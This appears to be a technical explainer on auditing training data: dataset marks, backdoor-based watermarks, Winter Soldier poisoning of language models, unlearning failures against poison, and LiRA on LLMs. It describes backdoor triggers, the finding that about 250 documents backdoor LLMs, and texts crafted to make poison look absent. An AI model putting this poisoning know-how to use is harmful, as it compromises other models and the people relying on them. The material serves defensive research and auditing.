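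Drawing the label at random would help, but it would not guarantee the intended 5% false-positive rate. All 30 queries share one label, so they amount to a single random draw. For any model, up to three of the ten labels could each receive 8 of the 30 answers, so the false-positive rate is guaranteed only to be at most 30%. *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024) found that an earlier method of marking images produced far more false positives than estimated.

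### Marks with correct labels

A developer who inspects the data may notice false labels. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hide in Plain Sight*, avoid them by using a shadow model to design the mark:

1. The owner trains a shadow model on similar data.
2. Starting from a blank pattern, they adjust its pixels until the shadow model classifies cats with the pattern as birds. No pixel may change by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.
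3. They add the pattern to pictures of birds, which keep their correct label, and publish them.
4. To test a model, they add a stronger version of the pattern to pictures of cats and count how often the model answers "bird".

With 0.1% of the training data marked (25 of 25,000 images on CIFAR-10), success rates ranged from 55% to 83% across the nine combinations of three datasets and three network designs. All were well above the thresholds set by the same statistical test as before. When Chen and colleagues reran the 2022 method, it passed the threshold in only one of the nine combinations. They marked 25 CIFAR-10 images, while the original experiment marked 50, which may explain part of the difference.

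Unlike random marks, this method gives only an estimate of the false-positive rate. The owner designs the pattern to make a clean model answer "bird", so it might have the same effect on other clean models. In the experiments, clean models gave the chosen label at most 1.3% of the time, but the researchers trained those models themselves, and the rate may differ for other models.

### Secret keys and "Winter Soldier"

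Bouaziz and colleagues combine poisoning with a proper random draw. Each of their secret keys is an image of random noise paired with a random label. The owner slightly alters a small share of the dataset's images, without changing their labels, so that training on them also pushes the model towards each key's label. The keys never appear in the data.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a model that did not train on the altered images has a 1% chance of including a key's label among its ten most likely answers. Each key has its own random label, so the number of hits follows a binomial distribution even if the model gives the same answers to every noise image. Such a model would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of getting three hits from ten keys.

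With 0.1% of the images altered, models matched 87.5% of the keys on average. The rate fell to 32.5% when the owner guessed wrongly how the developer would crop and distort the training images. When the network design also differed, the rate was sometimes 10% or less, which is no real evidence. The researchers also generated 20 keys and kept the ten that looked most promising. This selection could favour labels that clean models already give to noise, so an exact guarantee requires keeping all 20.

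*Winter Soldier* adapts this approach to language models. The owner draws a secret prompt and a secret response of random tokens (words or fragments of words), then uses their own language model to write poisoned texts whose gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient for the secret. Training on these texts teaches the model the secret response, although neither the prompt nor the response appears in the training data. A developer therefore cannot remove the mark by blocking text copied word for word from the training data.

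To test a model, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the secret's response is among the model's ℓ most likely tokens at that point. If the model did not train on the poison, each token passes with probability ℓ/V, where V is the vocabulary size. For ℓ = 20 and V = 49,136, that is about 1 in 2,457. If the owner has four secrets with five response tokens each, the chance that 5 of the 20 tokens pass for such a model is about 2 in 10 trillion.

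Poison made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the p-value (the chance of a result at least this strong if the model had not trained on the poison) was about 10⁻⁵⁵. Planting the secret directly and measuring its distance from the average gave a p-value of 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Larger models were easier to mark, and poison designed with a larger model also worked better on a smaller one. At 10⁻⁵⁵, a mistake in the owner's records is far more likely than a chance result.

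To use the method, the owner must know the developer's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, and must train a language model to write the poison. The poisoned texts look like gibberish, and an ordinary quality filter caught all of them. Developers may also try to clean marked images. *Anytime-Valid Detection of Unauthorized Data Use in Authentication and Machine Learning Systems* (Huang, 2026) presents a way to do this that makes detection harder while keeping the data useful. Such defences cause missed detections but do not invalidate a positive result.

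### How marks compare with shadow models

| Method | Before publication | Access to the target | Main cost | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow models with LiRA | Nothing | Probabilities | Often 64 or more trained models | Estimated |
| Random strings | Add one to many documents | Token probabilities | Queries | Proved |
| Two versions of each image | Publish one at random | Labels are enough | A hundred to tens of thousands of queries | Proved |
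| Backdoor with false labels | Mark and relabel samples | Labels | 30 queries | Assumes a rate for clean models |
| Backdoor with correct labels | Design a pattern and add it | Labels | One shadow model and 30 queries | Assumes a rate for clean models |
| *Winter Soldier* | Write and insert poisoned texts | Most likely tokens | Training a language model | Proved |

Huang and colleagues estimate that their queries cost between several dollars and a hundred dollars, and running them takes much less work than training a pool of shadow models. But planting a mark does not guarantee a known error rate. *SpectralCanary* (2026), a method for image generators, still compares the suspect model with one trained on unmarked data.

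In practice, the marking methods test whether a model trained on a set of marked data. With a single pair of images, the false-positive rate cannot be lower than 50%. A single document can carry one of 1,000 random strings, but a large model will rarely remember a string it has seen once. LiRA can test an individual sample if the shadow models leave out only that sample. A positive result from a mark also does not show where the developer got the data, since someone else may have copied the marked files into another collection.

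### Poison that someone else planted

An auditor who finds an attacker's poison usually cannot use these tests, because the attacker did not draw the trigger from a known list and there are no unused alternatives to compare it with. After finding a red square, the auditor could make squares in 999 other colours, but nothing shows that the attacker was equally likely to choose each colour. The attacker may have chosen red because models learn it easily, or a clean model may already respond to red squares.

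The test can still work if part of the poison is random by construction. Wei and colleagues demonstrated this with hashes, which are random-looking strings that a program computes from a file. Many were accidentally included in the training data of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model. Anyone can generate more random strings of the same type, so they had comparable unused samples without planning ahead. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times, and one hash of the longest type stood out after 12 occurrences. If an attacker's trigger contains a random string like this, an auditor can rank it against new ones. A high rank would show that the model trained on text containing the string, but not which poisoned document it came from.

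Investigators might also recover samples that the attacker made but never released. Suppose the attacker generated 500 triggered images and a script picked 250 of them at random to publish. The other 250 are fair comparisons. If the target did not train on a particular published image, that image has at most a 1 in 251 chance of ranking above all the unused ones, even if the target trained on the rest of the poison. The test's false-positive rate would not depend on shadow models, but the test would often miss an image that the target did train on, because each image in a large poison set has little effect of its own.

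## After a clean-up, does a negative result show that the poison is gone?

A negative membership result after a clean-up does not show that the poison is gone. The test uses the model's output on the removed samples, while a backdoor acts on new inputs that carry the trigger. Either the membership signal or the backdoor can disappear without the other.

Engineers often discover poison only after training a model on it. They can retrain the model without the poisoned samples, but this may take too much computation. The survey *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes unlearning as an intuitive way to recover the model instead. Unlearning methods adjust the trained weights, which takes much less computation than retraining. The samples to be removed form the forget set, and the rest of the training data form the retain set.

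### Comparing with retrained models

The engineers already know that the model trained on the poison, so the usual membership question has an answer before the test begins. They need to know whether the unlearned model still differs from one retrained without the forget set. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, adapted LiRA to this question and called the result U-LiRA. The "out" models are retrained models, as before, but the "in" models now train on the suspect samples and then unlearn them. For a whole poison set P, the procedure is:

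```
for each of T runs:
    D = a random dataset that includes P
    unlearned = unlearn(train(D), P)
    retrained = train(D without P)
    for each z in P:
        add log_odds(unlearned, z) to in_scores[z]
        add log_odds(retrained, z) to out_scores[z]
```

Fitting the curves and calculating the likelihood ratio then work as in LiRA.

Using ordinary "in" models can give the wrong answer. Take the mislabelled horse from the LiRA example, with an invented third row for models that have unlearned it:

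| Models | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the picture | −3.0 | 1.2 |
| Trained with it, no clean-up | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Trained with it, then unlearned | −1.2 | 0.8 |

Suppose the cleaned model returns −1.5, a probability of 0.18. Under ordinary LiRA, which compares the first two rows, this output is 34 times as likely to come from a model that never saw the picture. Under U-LiRA, which compares the first and third rows, it is 3 times as likely to come from an unlearned model. The clean-up removed most of the effect, but the ordinary test makes the removal look complete.

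Hayes and colleagues trained 256 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10. They unlearned 40 sets of 200 images from each classifier, which gave 10,240 unlearned models. They compared U-LiRA with a common test that applies one rule to all images. Before unlearning, both tests were right more than 78% of the time. After the two best unlearning methods, the common test's accuracy fell below 55%, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. The two tests ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so a test that needs less computation can help to choose between methods even if it cannot show that one has worked.

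The result from a single cleaned model also depends partly on chance. Hayes and colleagues trained 100 models on data that included a particular image, then made each model unlearn it, varying only the order of the training data. U-LiRA easily separated the unlearned group from the retrained group, but it wrongly classified ten of the 100 unlearned models as never having seen the image. Engineers should therefore repeat the training and clean-up several times and measure how much the unlearned and retrained groups overlap.

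The repetition takes a lot of computation. Grimes, Abidi and colleagues calculate in *Gone but Not Forgotten* that an earlier adaptation of LiRA took over 2.5 million unlearning runs for each method it tested. They propose an offline version that needs only one run but is a weaker test. They also found that methods that pass a basic membership test can fail stronger ones.

### Unlearning too much

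A clean-up can also push the model past the point where it matches a retrained one. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 planted ones. The planted examples were 100 random strings, 100 pieces of invented personal information and 100 "poison" examples, which paired harmless questions with false or hostile answers. They then tried to make the model unlearn each group by training it further on the rest of the data.

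U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80% for the poison and the personal information. For the random strings, the unlearned and retrained models had similar losses after two passes through the data. With more passes the losses differed again, because the unlearned models had a much higher loss on the strings than the retrained models, which had never seen them.

A test that only looks for unusually low loss would miss a cleaned model whose loss on the poisoned sample is unusually high. In the horse example, retrained models give "dog" a probability of about 0.05. A cleaned model that gives it 0.0001 does not behave like a model that never saw the picture. Engineers should therefore look for differences in both directions.

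*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) separates two questions that a single test can mix up. The first is whether a released model ever trained on a given sample. A test for this should use "out" models that never saw the sample but have unlearned other samples in the same way. The second is whether the clean-up matched retraining, and a test for that should use retrained models that have gone through no unlearning.

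The two comparisons can give very different answers. One method tested on CIFAR-10 removes small weights and then trains further on the retain set. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test's true-positive rate was 1.4% with the first comparison, barely better than guessing, and 23.3% with the second. In a related experiment, this method also damaged the model's memory of easily exposed images that had stayed in the training data. Accuracy on those images was 45%, compared with 96% after retraining. The second comparison is the relevant one for a poison clean-up, because retraining is the standard that the clean-up has to meet.

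*SMI* (2026) argues that membership tests are poorly suited to auditing unlearning, and presents a proof that they make unavoidable errors when used this way. It instead estimates what share of the forget set still looks like training data, without using shadow models.

### Do unlearning methods remove poison?

The most direct evidence comes from Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They poisoned training sets, gave each unlearning method the complete list of poisoned samples, and measured whether the poison still worked. They used four kinds of poison:

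- **Targeted:** small changes to correctly labelled images make the model misclassify one chosen test image.
- **Backdoor:** movie reviews containing the word "Disney" teach a language model to give the attacker's answer when that word appears.
- **Indiscriminate:** altered images lower the model's accuracy on everything.
- **Gaussian:** random noise added to samples does no harm but leaves a measurable trace.

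The image model was ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The language model was GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned for 10 epochs to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. In the main experiments, the poison made up 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data. Each unlearning method could use up to 10% of the computation used for the original training, which Pawelczyk and colleagues consider generous.

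None of the eight methods matched retraining across these tests. The table shows six of the methods on CIFAR-10 with 1,250 poisoned images (2.5%). The last column gives the true-positive rate of the Gaussian test (explained below) at a 1% false-positive rate, so a perfect clean-up would score 1%.

| Method | What it does | Accuracy after indiscriminate poison | Gaussian test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clean-up | | 69.6% | 3.1% |
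| Gradient descent | Trains further on the retain set | 86.7% | 2.9% |
| CFk | The same, but only for the last layers | 63.8% | 3.0% |
| EUk | Resets the last layers and retrains them | 43.3% | 2.4% |
| Noisy gradient descent | Trains further with added noise | 10% | 1.6% |
| NegGrad+ | Lowers the loss on the retain set and raises it on the forget set | 10% | 2.3% |
| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss on the forget set | 10% | 1.6% |
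| Retraining | | 89.2% | 1% |

Gradient descent repaired most of the damage from indiscriminate poison but left the Gaussian trace almost unchanged. Gradient ascent removed much of the trace, but in that experiment it also cut the model's accuracy to 72%, compared with 91% after retraining. Three methods lowered the accuracy of the model damaged by indiscriminate poison to chance level for ten classes.

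The other two methods are SCRUB and SSD. SCRUB trains the model to match its earlier outputs on the retain set and to differ from them on the forget set. It restored accuracy to 84.2% after indiscriminate poisoning but failed against targeted poisoning. SSD shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set, but no setting that Pawelczyk and colleagues tried removed the Gaussian trace.

Unlearning methods did not work equally well across tasks. Gradient ascent partly removed targeted and Gaussian poison from ResNet-18 but was less effective on GPT-2. *MUBox* (2025) also found that results varied with the type and setting of the attack. One method preserved accuracy when it unlearned 2,500 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images but not when it unlearned 5,000.

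Pawelczyk and colleagues used a simple loss threshold as a comparison membership test, and it made the clean-up methods look much better. At a false-positive rate of 1%, most of the cleaned models looked about as good as retrained ones. But at such low rates this test did no better than guessing even before the clean-up, so it could not show whether the clean-up had worked. The experiment shows that a weak test can hide a failed clean-up, but not that U-LiRA would have missed the same failures.

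The targeted attack failed on 71% of the chosen test images before any clean-up, so those images can't show whether unlearning worked. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested a backdoor only on text. Earlier work had some success using SSD against image backdoors with a visible pattern, even with an incomplete list of the poisoned samples. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that their own attacks were harder to remove.

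### Why the methods fail

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that poison moves the model's weights further than the same number of clean samples would, so a short clean-up cannot move them back. They found this larger shift in a simple classifier trained on ResNet-18's features.

The other explanation is that further training on clean samples changes the model in the wrong direction. In a linear model trained on artificial data, these changes were almost at right angles to the change needed to undo the poison, so more training of this kind would barely help. Both experiments used models far simpler than a deep network, so they support the explanations without proving them.

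The backdoor with the red square illustrates the second explanation. The retain set contains no red squares, so a model that still answers "dog" whenever one appears has no higher loss on that set than a model without the backdoor. Further training on the retain set therefore does little to remove the backdoor.

### The Gaussian test

The Gaussian test measures whether a model still depends on noise that the tester added to its training data. It has three steps:

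1. Take a training image x with label y. Draw a noise vector ξ with d independent normal values, each with mean 0 and variance σ². Train on x + ξ and keep a record of ξ.
2. After the clean-up, calculate g, the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the pixels of the original x. It shows how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly.
3. Calculate the score

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (σ‖g‖)

where ⟨g, ξ⟩ is the sum of the products g_i·ξ_i and ‖g‖ is the length of g.

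Suppose the model does not depend on ξ, as after perfect unlearning. Then g does not depend on ξ either, and we can treat it as a fixed vector. Each product g_i·ξ_i is normal with mean 0 and variance g_i²σ², so their sum has variance σ²‖g‖². Dividing the sum by σ‖g‖ gives a standard normal variable, whatever the model's architecture.

If the model did learn from the noisy image, its loss at x + ξ should be unusually low. For small noise,

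loss(x + ξ) ≈ loss(x) + ⟨g, ξ⟩

so a low loss on the left makes ⟨g, ξ⟩ negative on average. In one experiment with 750 noisy images, the average score was −0.35 before the clean-up and −0.23 after noisy gradient descent. The spread stayed close to 1.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, a shift of size μ gives a true-positive rate of Φ(μ − 2.33). This is only 2.4% and 1.8% for these two shifts, so the test provides very little evidence about any single image. It is far stronger for the group, because the average of 750 independent scores has a standard error of only 1/√750 ≈ 0.037. The average after the clean-up is therefore more than six standard errors from zero.

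This is a membership test, because it separates noise that was in the training data from fresh noise that was not. It needs no shadow models because the tester generated the noise and so already knows how non-members score. The random marks in the previous section work the same way, and both tests have a known false-positive rate. Preparing the noise took about half a minute for ResNet-18, compared with about a week for the indiscriminate poison.

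The test has several blind spots:

- The tester must add the noise before training, so it cannot test for poison that an attacker planted. Engineers can use it to judge an unlearning method, but not to confirm that the method removed a particular backdoor.
- It requires the model's gradients, which an outsider with access only to predictions cannot calculate exactly.
- Each image carries different noise, so the images teach the model no common rule. A method might erase these separate traces and still leave a rule that 500 triggered images taught together.
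- Raising the loss on the forget set can push some scores above zero while others stay below it. The average could then be close to zero although the model still depends on the noise, so the tester should look at the spread of the scores too.

### How a backdoor can survive a negative result

A membership test on one triggered image may find nothing because each image in a large poison set has little influence individually. Testing the whole forget set against retrained models avoids that problem, but a backdoor can still survive in two ways.

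The engineers may not have found all the poison. Suppose they find 400 of the 500 images with the red square and retrain without them. A membership test on those 400 will correctly be negative, since the new model never saw them. But the other 100 may be enough to teach it the backdoor again. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) stress that retraining, the gold standard for privacy, fails as a remedy here. They developed a version of SSD that starts from a partial list of the poison and tries to remove the trigger's whole effect.

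The clean-up may also work only on the listed images. Suppose all 500 are photos of horses, and the engineers raise the model's loss on "dog" for each of them. The model could learn that a horse with a red square is not a dog, but still call a boat with a red square a dog. On the 500 images, its outputs might match those of retrained models closely enough to pass U-LiRA. Only new photos of other things with the red square would reveal the backdoor.

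A membership test can also be positive on a model whose backdoor no longer works. The clean-up may break the link between the square and "dog" but leave traces of individual photos, such as an unusual background. It may overshoot, as it did with the random strings in PaLM 2. Or it may make the model less confident about everything, so its outputs differ from a retrained model's for reasons unrelated to the poison. A positive result therefore shows that the clean-up did not have the same effect as retraining, but not that the model is dangerous.

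All of this assumes that whoever cleaned the model was honest. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a dishonest provider can pass current verification methods and still keep the information it was supposed to remove. If the provider has a reason to cheat, an outside auditor should not treat a passed check as proof that the information is gone.

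### Turning membership guesses into a bound

Some unlearning methods come with a mathematical guarantee. It sets the same limit of e^ε as differential privacy, but compares an unlearned model with a retrained one. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use membership guesses to find a lower bound on ε:

1. Divide the candidate samples into m groups.
2. Pick half of the groups at random, train on them together with the retain set, and then unlearn them.
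3. Guess from the finished model which groups it had trained on, using a test like LiRA. The tester may skip uncertain groups.
4. Repeat, and convert the number of correct guesses into a bound.

Successful unlearning should make the finished models look alike, whichever groups they trained on. If each is within a factor of e^ε of the retrained model, any two are within e^(2ε) of each other. With six groups there are 20 ways to choose half, so a blind guess is completely right 5% of the time. Under the guarantee, the chance of a completely right guess is at most

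e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + 19)

If a tester were right 90% of the time, e^(2ε) would have to be at least 171, so ε would be at least 2.6. The real calculation also allows for chance, because the number of runs is limited.

For methods without a guarantee in the setting tested, the bounds were often very large. The CIFAR-100 results are for randomly chosen candidates, and the second dataset is text from Shakespeare's plays:

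| Method | CIFAR-100 | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the retain set | 81.5 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | 79.5 | 0.2 |
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 4.2 |

The Hessian-based method uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how the weights would change without the forget set. Its proof assumes a convex loss (one with a single valley), which neural networks do not have, and it had the worst result on CIFAR-100. Engineers can therefore rely on a guarantee only after checking that its assumptions hold for their model.

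For methods whose guarantees did apply, the bounds were small. One method, which limits the size of the weights and adds noise, had a bound of about zero even when its guarantee allowed an ε of 100,000.

Methods with and without guarantees do differ, but the gap is hard to measure. On CIFAR-100, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used 4,500 single images to test the methods without guarantees and six groups of 750 images to test those with guarantees, because larger groups leave a stronger trace. With six groups and 100 runs, even a tester who was always right could prove only that ε is at least about 3.2. A lower bound near zero also means only that this tester found nothing.

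Practical guarantees usually allow a small extra probability, δ, of breaking the e^ε limit, but the audit's main result also assumes that δ is zero. A large bound therefore disproves a guarantee with δ = 0, but not necessarily one that allows a positive δ.

A guarantee with a small ε is still worth more than a negative test, because it covers every behaviour of the model, including its response to a trigger on new images. Suppose 1% of retrained models would respond to the red square. If ε is 0.5 for the whole poison set and δ is zero, at most 1.65% of unlearned models would respond to it. An ε of 100 would make the guarantee useless, and even a small ε doesn't cover poison that the engineers never found.

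### Checks to run together

To check a clean-up, engineers need a membership test on the removed samples, a measurement of the attack success rate on new triggered images, and retrained models to compare both with. The new images should cover several classes, including ones that the poisoner did not use. The attack success rate should match that of the retrained models, which may not be zero because some patterns affect clean models too. The engineers should also compare accuracy on clean images, because a ruined model can have a low attack success rate.

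| Removed samples | Trigger on new images | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Like retrained models | Like retrained models | Neither check found remaining poison |
| Like retrained models | Works more often | The clean-up affected only the listed samples |
| Unlike retrained models | Like retrained models | Traces of the samples remain, or the clean-up overshot |
| Unlike retrained models | Works more often | The clean-up failed |

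The comparison won't reveal poison that is still in the retain set, because the retrained models will have the backdoor too and the cleaned model will match them. A high attack success rate in both the cleaned and retrained models is a reason to search the data again.

Retraining also takes the computation that unlearning is meant to save. Engineers with enough computing power to retrain the full model should deploy the retrained one, and use the attack success rate to check for poison they missed. Otherwise, they can plant similar poison in a smaller model and run all the checks there, then measure the full model's attack success rate and accuracy. The smaller experiment is only a guide, since the methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested often worked on one model and failed on another.

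## Does the method work on large language models?

The method works on language models fine-tuned on a small dataset, but it is much weaker on the huge datasets used for pretraining. It is weakest when testing for a single document among hundreds that share a trigger.

A language model predicts each token in a text from the ones before it, and its loss on a document is the average cross-entropy over the tokens. A tester can therefore run LiRA on documents much as on images, using this loss in place of the log-odds for a label. The two main stages of training are pretraining, on a vast collection of text mostly from the web, and fine-tuning, on a smaller dataset that teaches the model a task or a style.

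### Why pretraining is hard to test

A single document is a tiny fraction of a pretraining dataset. Souly and colleagues, for example, trained a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on 260 billion tokens, so a document of 1,000 tokens would be one part in 260 million. Developers also tend to go through pretraining data only once, while the image classifiers in earlier sections were often trained on each picture about 100 times.

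Shadow models for a large language model also take a lot of compute. Training 128 of them at the target's size takes 128 times as much compute as training the target. Web text also contains many near-copies. The same news story, licence or quotation appears on thousands of pages, so a document outside the training data may share long passages with documents in it.

*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a single sample leaves a weaker trace as models and datasets grow and training makes fewer passes over the data. Newer methods therefore combine evidence from many samples to test whether a model was trained on a whole dataset.

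### LiRA on pretrained models

Most tests of large language models have avoided shadow models because of the cost, and many did no better than guessing. It was unclear whether the tests were too weak or the models revealed too little. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, tried to settle this by running LiRA in full. (The work is separate from their study of unlearning in the previous section.)

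The researchers pretrained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, using the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The data came from C4, a collection of web text. For each experiment, they fixed a pool of documents and trained each model on a random half of it. The largest pool held about 100 million documents, so each model's training set was about 500 times as large as those in earlier work of this kind.

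In the main experiment, they imitated ordinary pretraining. Each model made one pass through its data and saw 20 tokens per parameter, which follows a common rule for getting the most out of a fixed amount of computation. LiRA used 128 shadow models, and the results were:

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
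| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA beat random guessing at every model size but never reached an AUC of 0.7. More shadow models would not have helped much. For the model with 140 million parameters, increasing the "in" and "out" models from 128 of each to 256 of each raised the AUC by only 0.2%.

Model size has an uneven effect on the results. Hayes and colleagues had expected similar results at every size because they increased the data in proportion to the model. They suggest that small differences between training runs may explain some of the variation, and that another rule for choosing the amount of data might give more consistent results. When they trained every model on the same 8.3 million documents, the true-positive rate rose steadily with size. Larger models seem to retain more about each document when trained on the same data, but developers rarely keep the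 data the same as models grow. Commercial models are also far larger than any in the experiment, and the table shows no trend that an auditor could extend to them.

The AUC passed 0.7 only when training departed from normal practice, for example by using less data. With 140 million parameters and one pass, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about 1 million documents, where the rule recommends 7 million. It was below 0.7 for much smaller and much larger datasets.

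Repeated passes had a clearer effect. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through its full dataset. Two passes through half the data, which takes the same amount of computation, gave an AUC of 0.744. In another experiment, ten passes raised the AUC of a 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797. The higher AUC overstates the benefit for an auditor who needs a very low false-positive rate, because at the lowest rates the test sometimes found fewer members after later passes than after earlier ones.

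Documents tended to be easier to detect if they were longer, contained rarer words, or appeared late in training. A poisoned document full of unusual strings may therefore be easier to detect than an average web page, but this also depends on when the model saw it, which the auditor is unlikely to know.

### Stable averages and unstable decisions

A test can have a reliable AUC even if many of its individual predictions depend on chance. To measure this, Hayes and colleagues trained 127 target models, each with 302 million parameters, on the same 500,000 documents, changing only the random seed that set the order of the documents. They then ran LiRA on all the targets with one set of shadow models.

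The AUC was 0.752 and varied by only about 0.007 between targets. The answers for individual documents varied far more. For each document, the researchers calculated the flip rate, the chance that two of the targets give different answers. If the test flags the document in a share q of the targets, the flip rate is roughly

2q(1 − q)

The flip rate is 0 when all the targets agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. With the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 2%, 18.4% of members had flip rates that were statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. For each of these documents, the test flagged between 52 and 75 of the 127 targets. In total, 39.8% of members had a flip rate of at least 0.4.

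The problem remained at a stricter threshold. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 15% of the true positives were documents whose results resembled coin tosses, and 42% were documents with a flip rate of at least 0.4.

This can happen even when the average is steady. Suppose a test always flags 100 of 1,000 members, never flags 700, and flags each of the other 200 half the time. It will flag about 200 members in every target, give or take 7, so the true-positive rate stays close to 20%. But about half of those members are flagged by luck, and a new target would produce a different selection. AUC also stays steady, because it averages over a very large number of comparisons and the luck cancels out.

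An unstable answer can still be useful evidence. Take a document that the test flags in 50% of the models trained on it. If the test also flags it in 2% of the models trained without it, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 25 and is fairly strong evidence. If the test flags it in 35% of the models trained without it, the ratio is only 1.4. The flip rate cannot distinguish these cases, because all 127 target models had the same training data, so each document was in all of them or none. In the example that Hayes and colleagues plot, the "in" and "out" curves overlap heavily, which is the worse case. An auditor can find out which case applies by counting how often the test flags the suspect document in the "out" shadow models. In both cases a negative answer is weak evidence, since the test misses half of the models trained on the document.

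### What counts as the same document?

Near-copies make the membership question itself ambiguous. Mangaokar and colleagues put the wider definition from the first section, which also counts close paraphrases as members, in mathematical form. They choose a measure of distance between texts and a radius r, and count a text as a member if the training data contain at least one text within that radius. A radius of zero gives the strict definition. They tried three wider versions, which count two texts as neighbours if they:

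- share a run of seven tokens;
- have similar meanings, according to a separate model that turns texts into lists of numbers;
- need few enough edits to turn one into the other.

The wider definition fits what language models learn, since a model can often complete a passage that it has met only in reworded form. It does not make the tests safe from tampering. Mangaokar and colleagues prove that a test's success on clean data limits its success on poisoned data. Let A be the average score that the test gives a text when it is a member, minus the average score when it is not. Then

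A_clean + A_poisoned ≤ δ

where δ measures how well an attacker can imitate the effect of one text with another. The proof relies on a mismatch between the definition and the test. Some texts fall just outside the radius but affect the test's score almost as a true neighbour would. Others fall just inside it and have almost no effect. An attacker who swaps such texts into the data leaves the correct answer unchanged and reverses the score. If the imitation is perfect, δ is zero, and a test with an advantage of 0.4 on clean data has an advantage of −0.4 or lower on poisoned data. The better the test was, the more wrong it becomes.

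They checked this on Pythia, a family of open language models, by fine-tuning the version with 6.9 billion parameters for one pass on 100,000 ordinary texts and 500 test records. With the seven-token definition, the results on records containing personal information were:

| Test | AUC, clean data | AUC, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the loss with another model's | 0.647 | 0.089 |
| Loss alone | 0.587 | 0.252 |
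| Least likely tokens only | 0.561 | 0.408 |

The test that did best on clean data did worst on poisoned data, as the theorem predicts. With the definition based on meaning, the first test fell from 0.632 to 0.281. Pooling the evidence over a whole dataset did not help, because the pooled test classified members as non-members and non-members as members. The experiments covered only fine-tuning, and none of the tests used shadow models trained with and without each record. The theorem applies to any test, but how much LiRA's performance would drop in practice is unknown.

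A third party can therefore cause an auditor to get a false result even when the developer is honest. Someone with a grievance could publish texts that make a model appear to have trained on their book. An attacker who has poisoned a dataset could add texts that make the poison look absent.

The wider definition also works poorly for poisoned samples. In the main attack that Souly and colleagues studied, each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters from a public document, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. The poisoned copy shares many runs of seven tokens with the clean original, so the wider definition would count it as a member even if the model had trained only on the original. The auditor can avoid this by using the strict definition and scoring only the tokens after the trigger.

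### One poisoned document among hundreds

As described earlier, 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor every model that Souly and colleagues trained, but 100 were not. The study, by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others, shows that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the data. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor was about equally strong in both, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

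If the backdoor has almost no effect at 100 documents and its full effect at 250, each additional document in that range contributes 1/150 of the effect on average, or about 0.7%. The study did not test any numbers in between, so the rise may be steeper in places. If an attacker plants 500 documents, well above the 250 needed for the full effect, removing one would change almost nothing in the model's response to the trigger.

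The rest of a poisoned document might still reveal whether the model was trained on it. In the gibberish attack, each poisoned document ended with its own random tokens, and no other document could teach the model that exact sequence. An "in" model might therefore give those tokens slightly higher probabilities than an "out" model would, even though both produce gibberish after the trigger. After a single pass through billions of tokens, this difference is probably too small to detect. In the work on random marks described earlier, Wei and colleagues could reliably detect random strings in the language model BLOOM only when the strings occurred at least 90 times in its training data. If the attacker uses the same response in every document, no document has a unique ending to detect.

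A negative LiRA result on one such document is therefore almost no evidence about whether the document was in a model's pretraining data. The auditor should instead test the whole group (design B) or measure how the target model responds to the trigger in new prompts.

For a group test, the auditor may be able to use shadow models much smaller than the target, but should then keep the number of poisoned documents the same, not the percentage. If the target trained on 250 poisoned documents among 260 billion tokens, a shadow model with a twentieth of the data should also get 250, because 12 or 13 would probably have no effect. The finding supports using smaller models to estimate the strength of the backdoor, but not the trace of a single document, which varied unevenly with model size in the experiments by Hayes and colleagues.

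How the poison is spread through the training data matters to some extent. In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining a Pythia model and varied how many poisoned samples each training step contained. When they packed many into the same step, the model needed more poisoned samples in total to learn the backdoor. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate steps that include poison. The auditor should therefore scatter the poison at random through the shadow models' training data, unless there is reason to think that it was grouped together in the developer's data.

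### Fine-tuning makes the test stronger

Membership inference works much better on fine-tuning data, because the datasets are small and developers often make several passes over them. *Win-k* (2025) measured the effect of the number of passes on a 160-million-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned on news articles. The AUC of its tests rose substantially with each of the first two passes, but only a little with the third.

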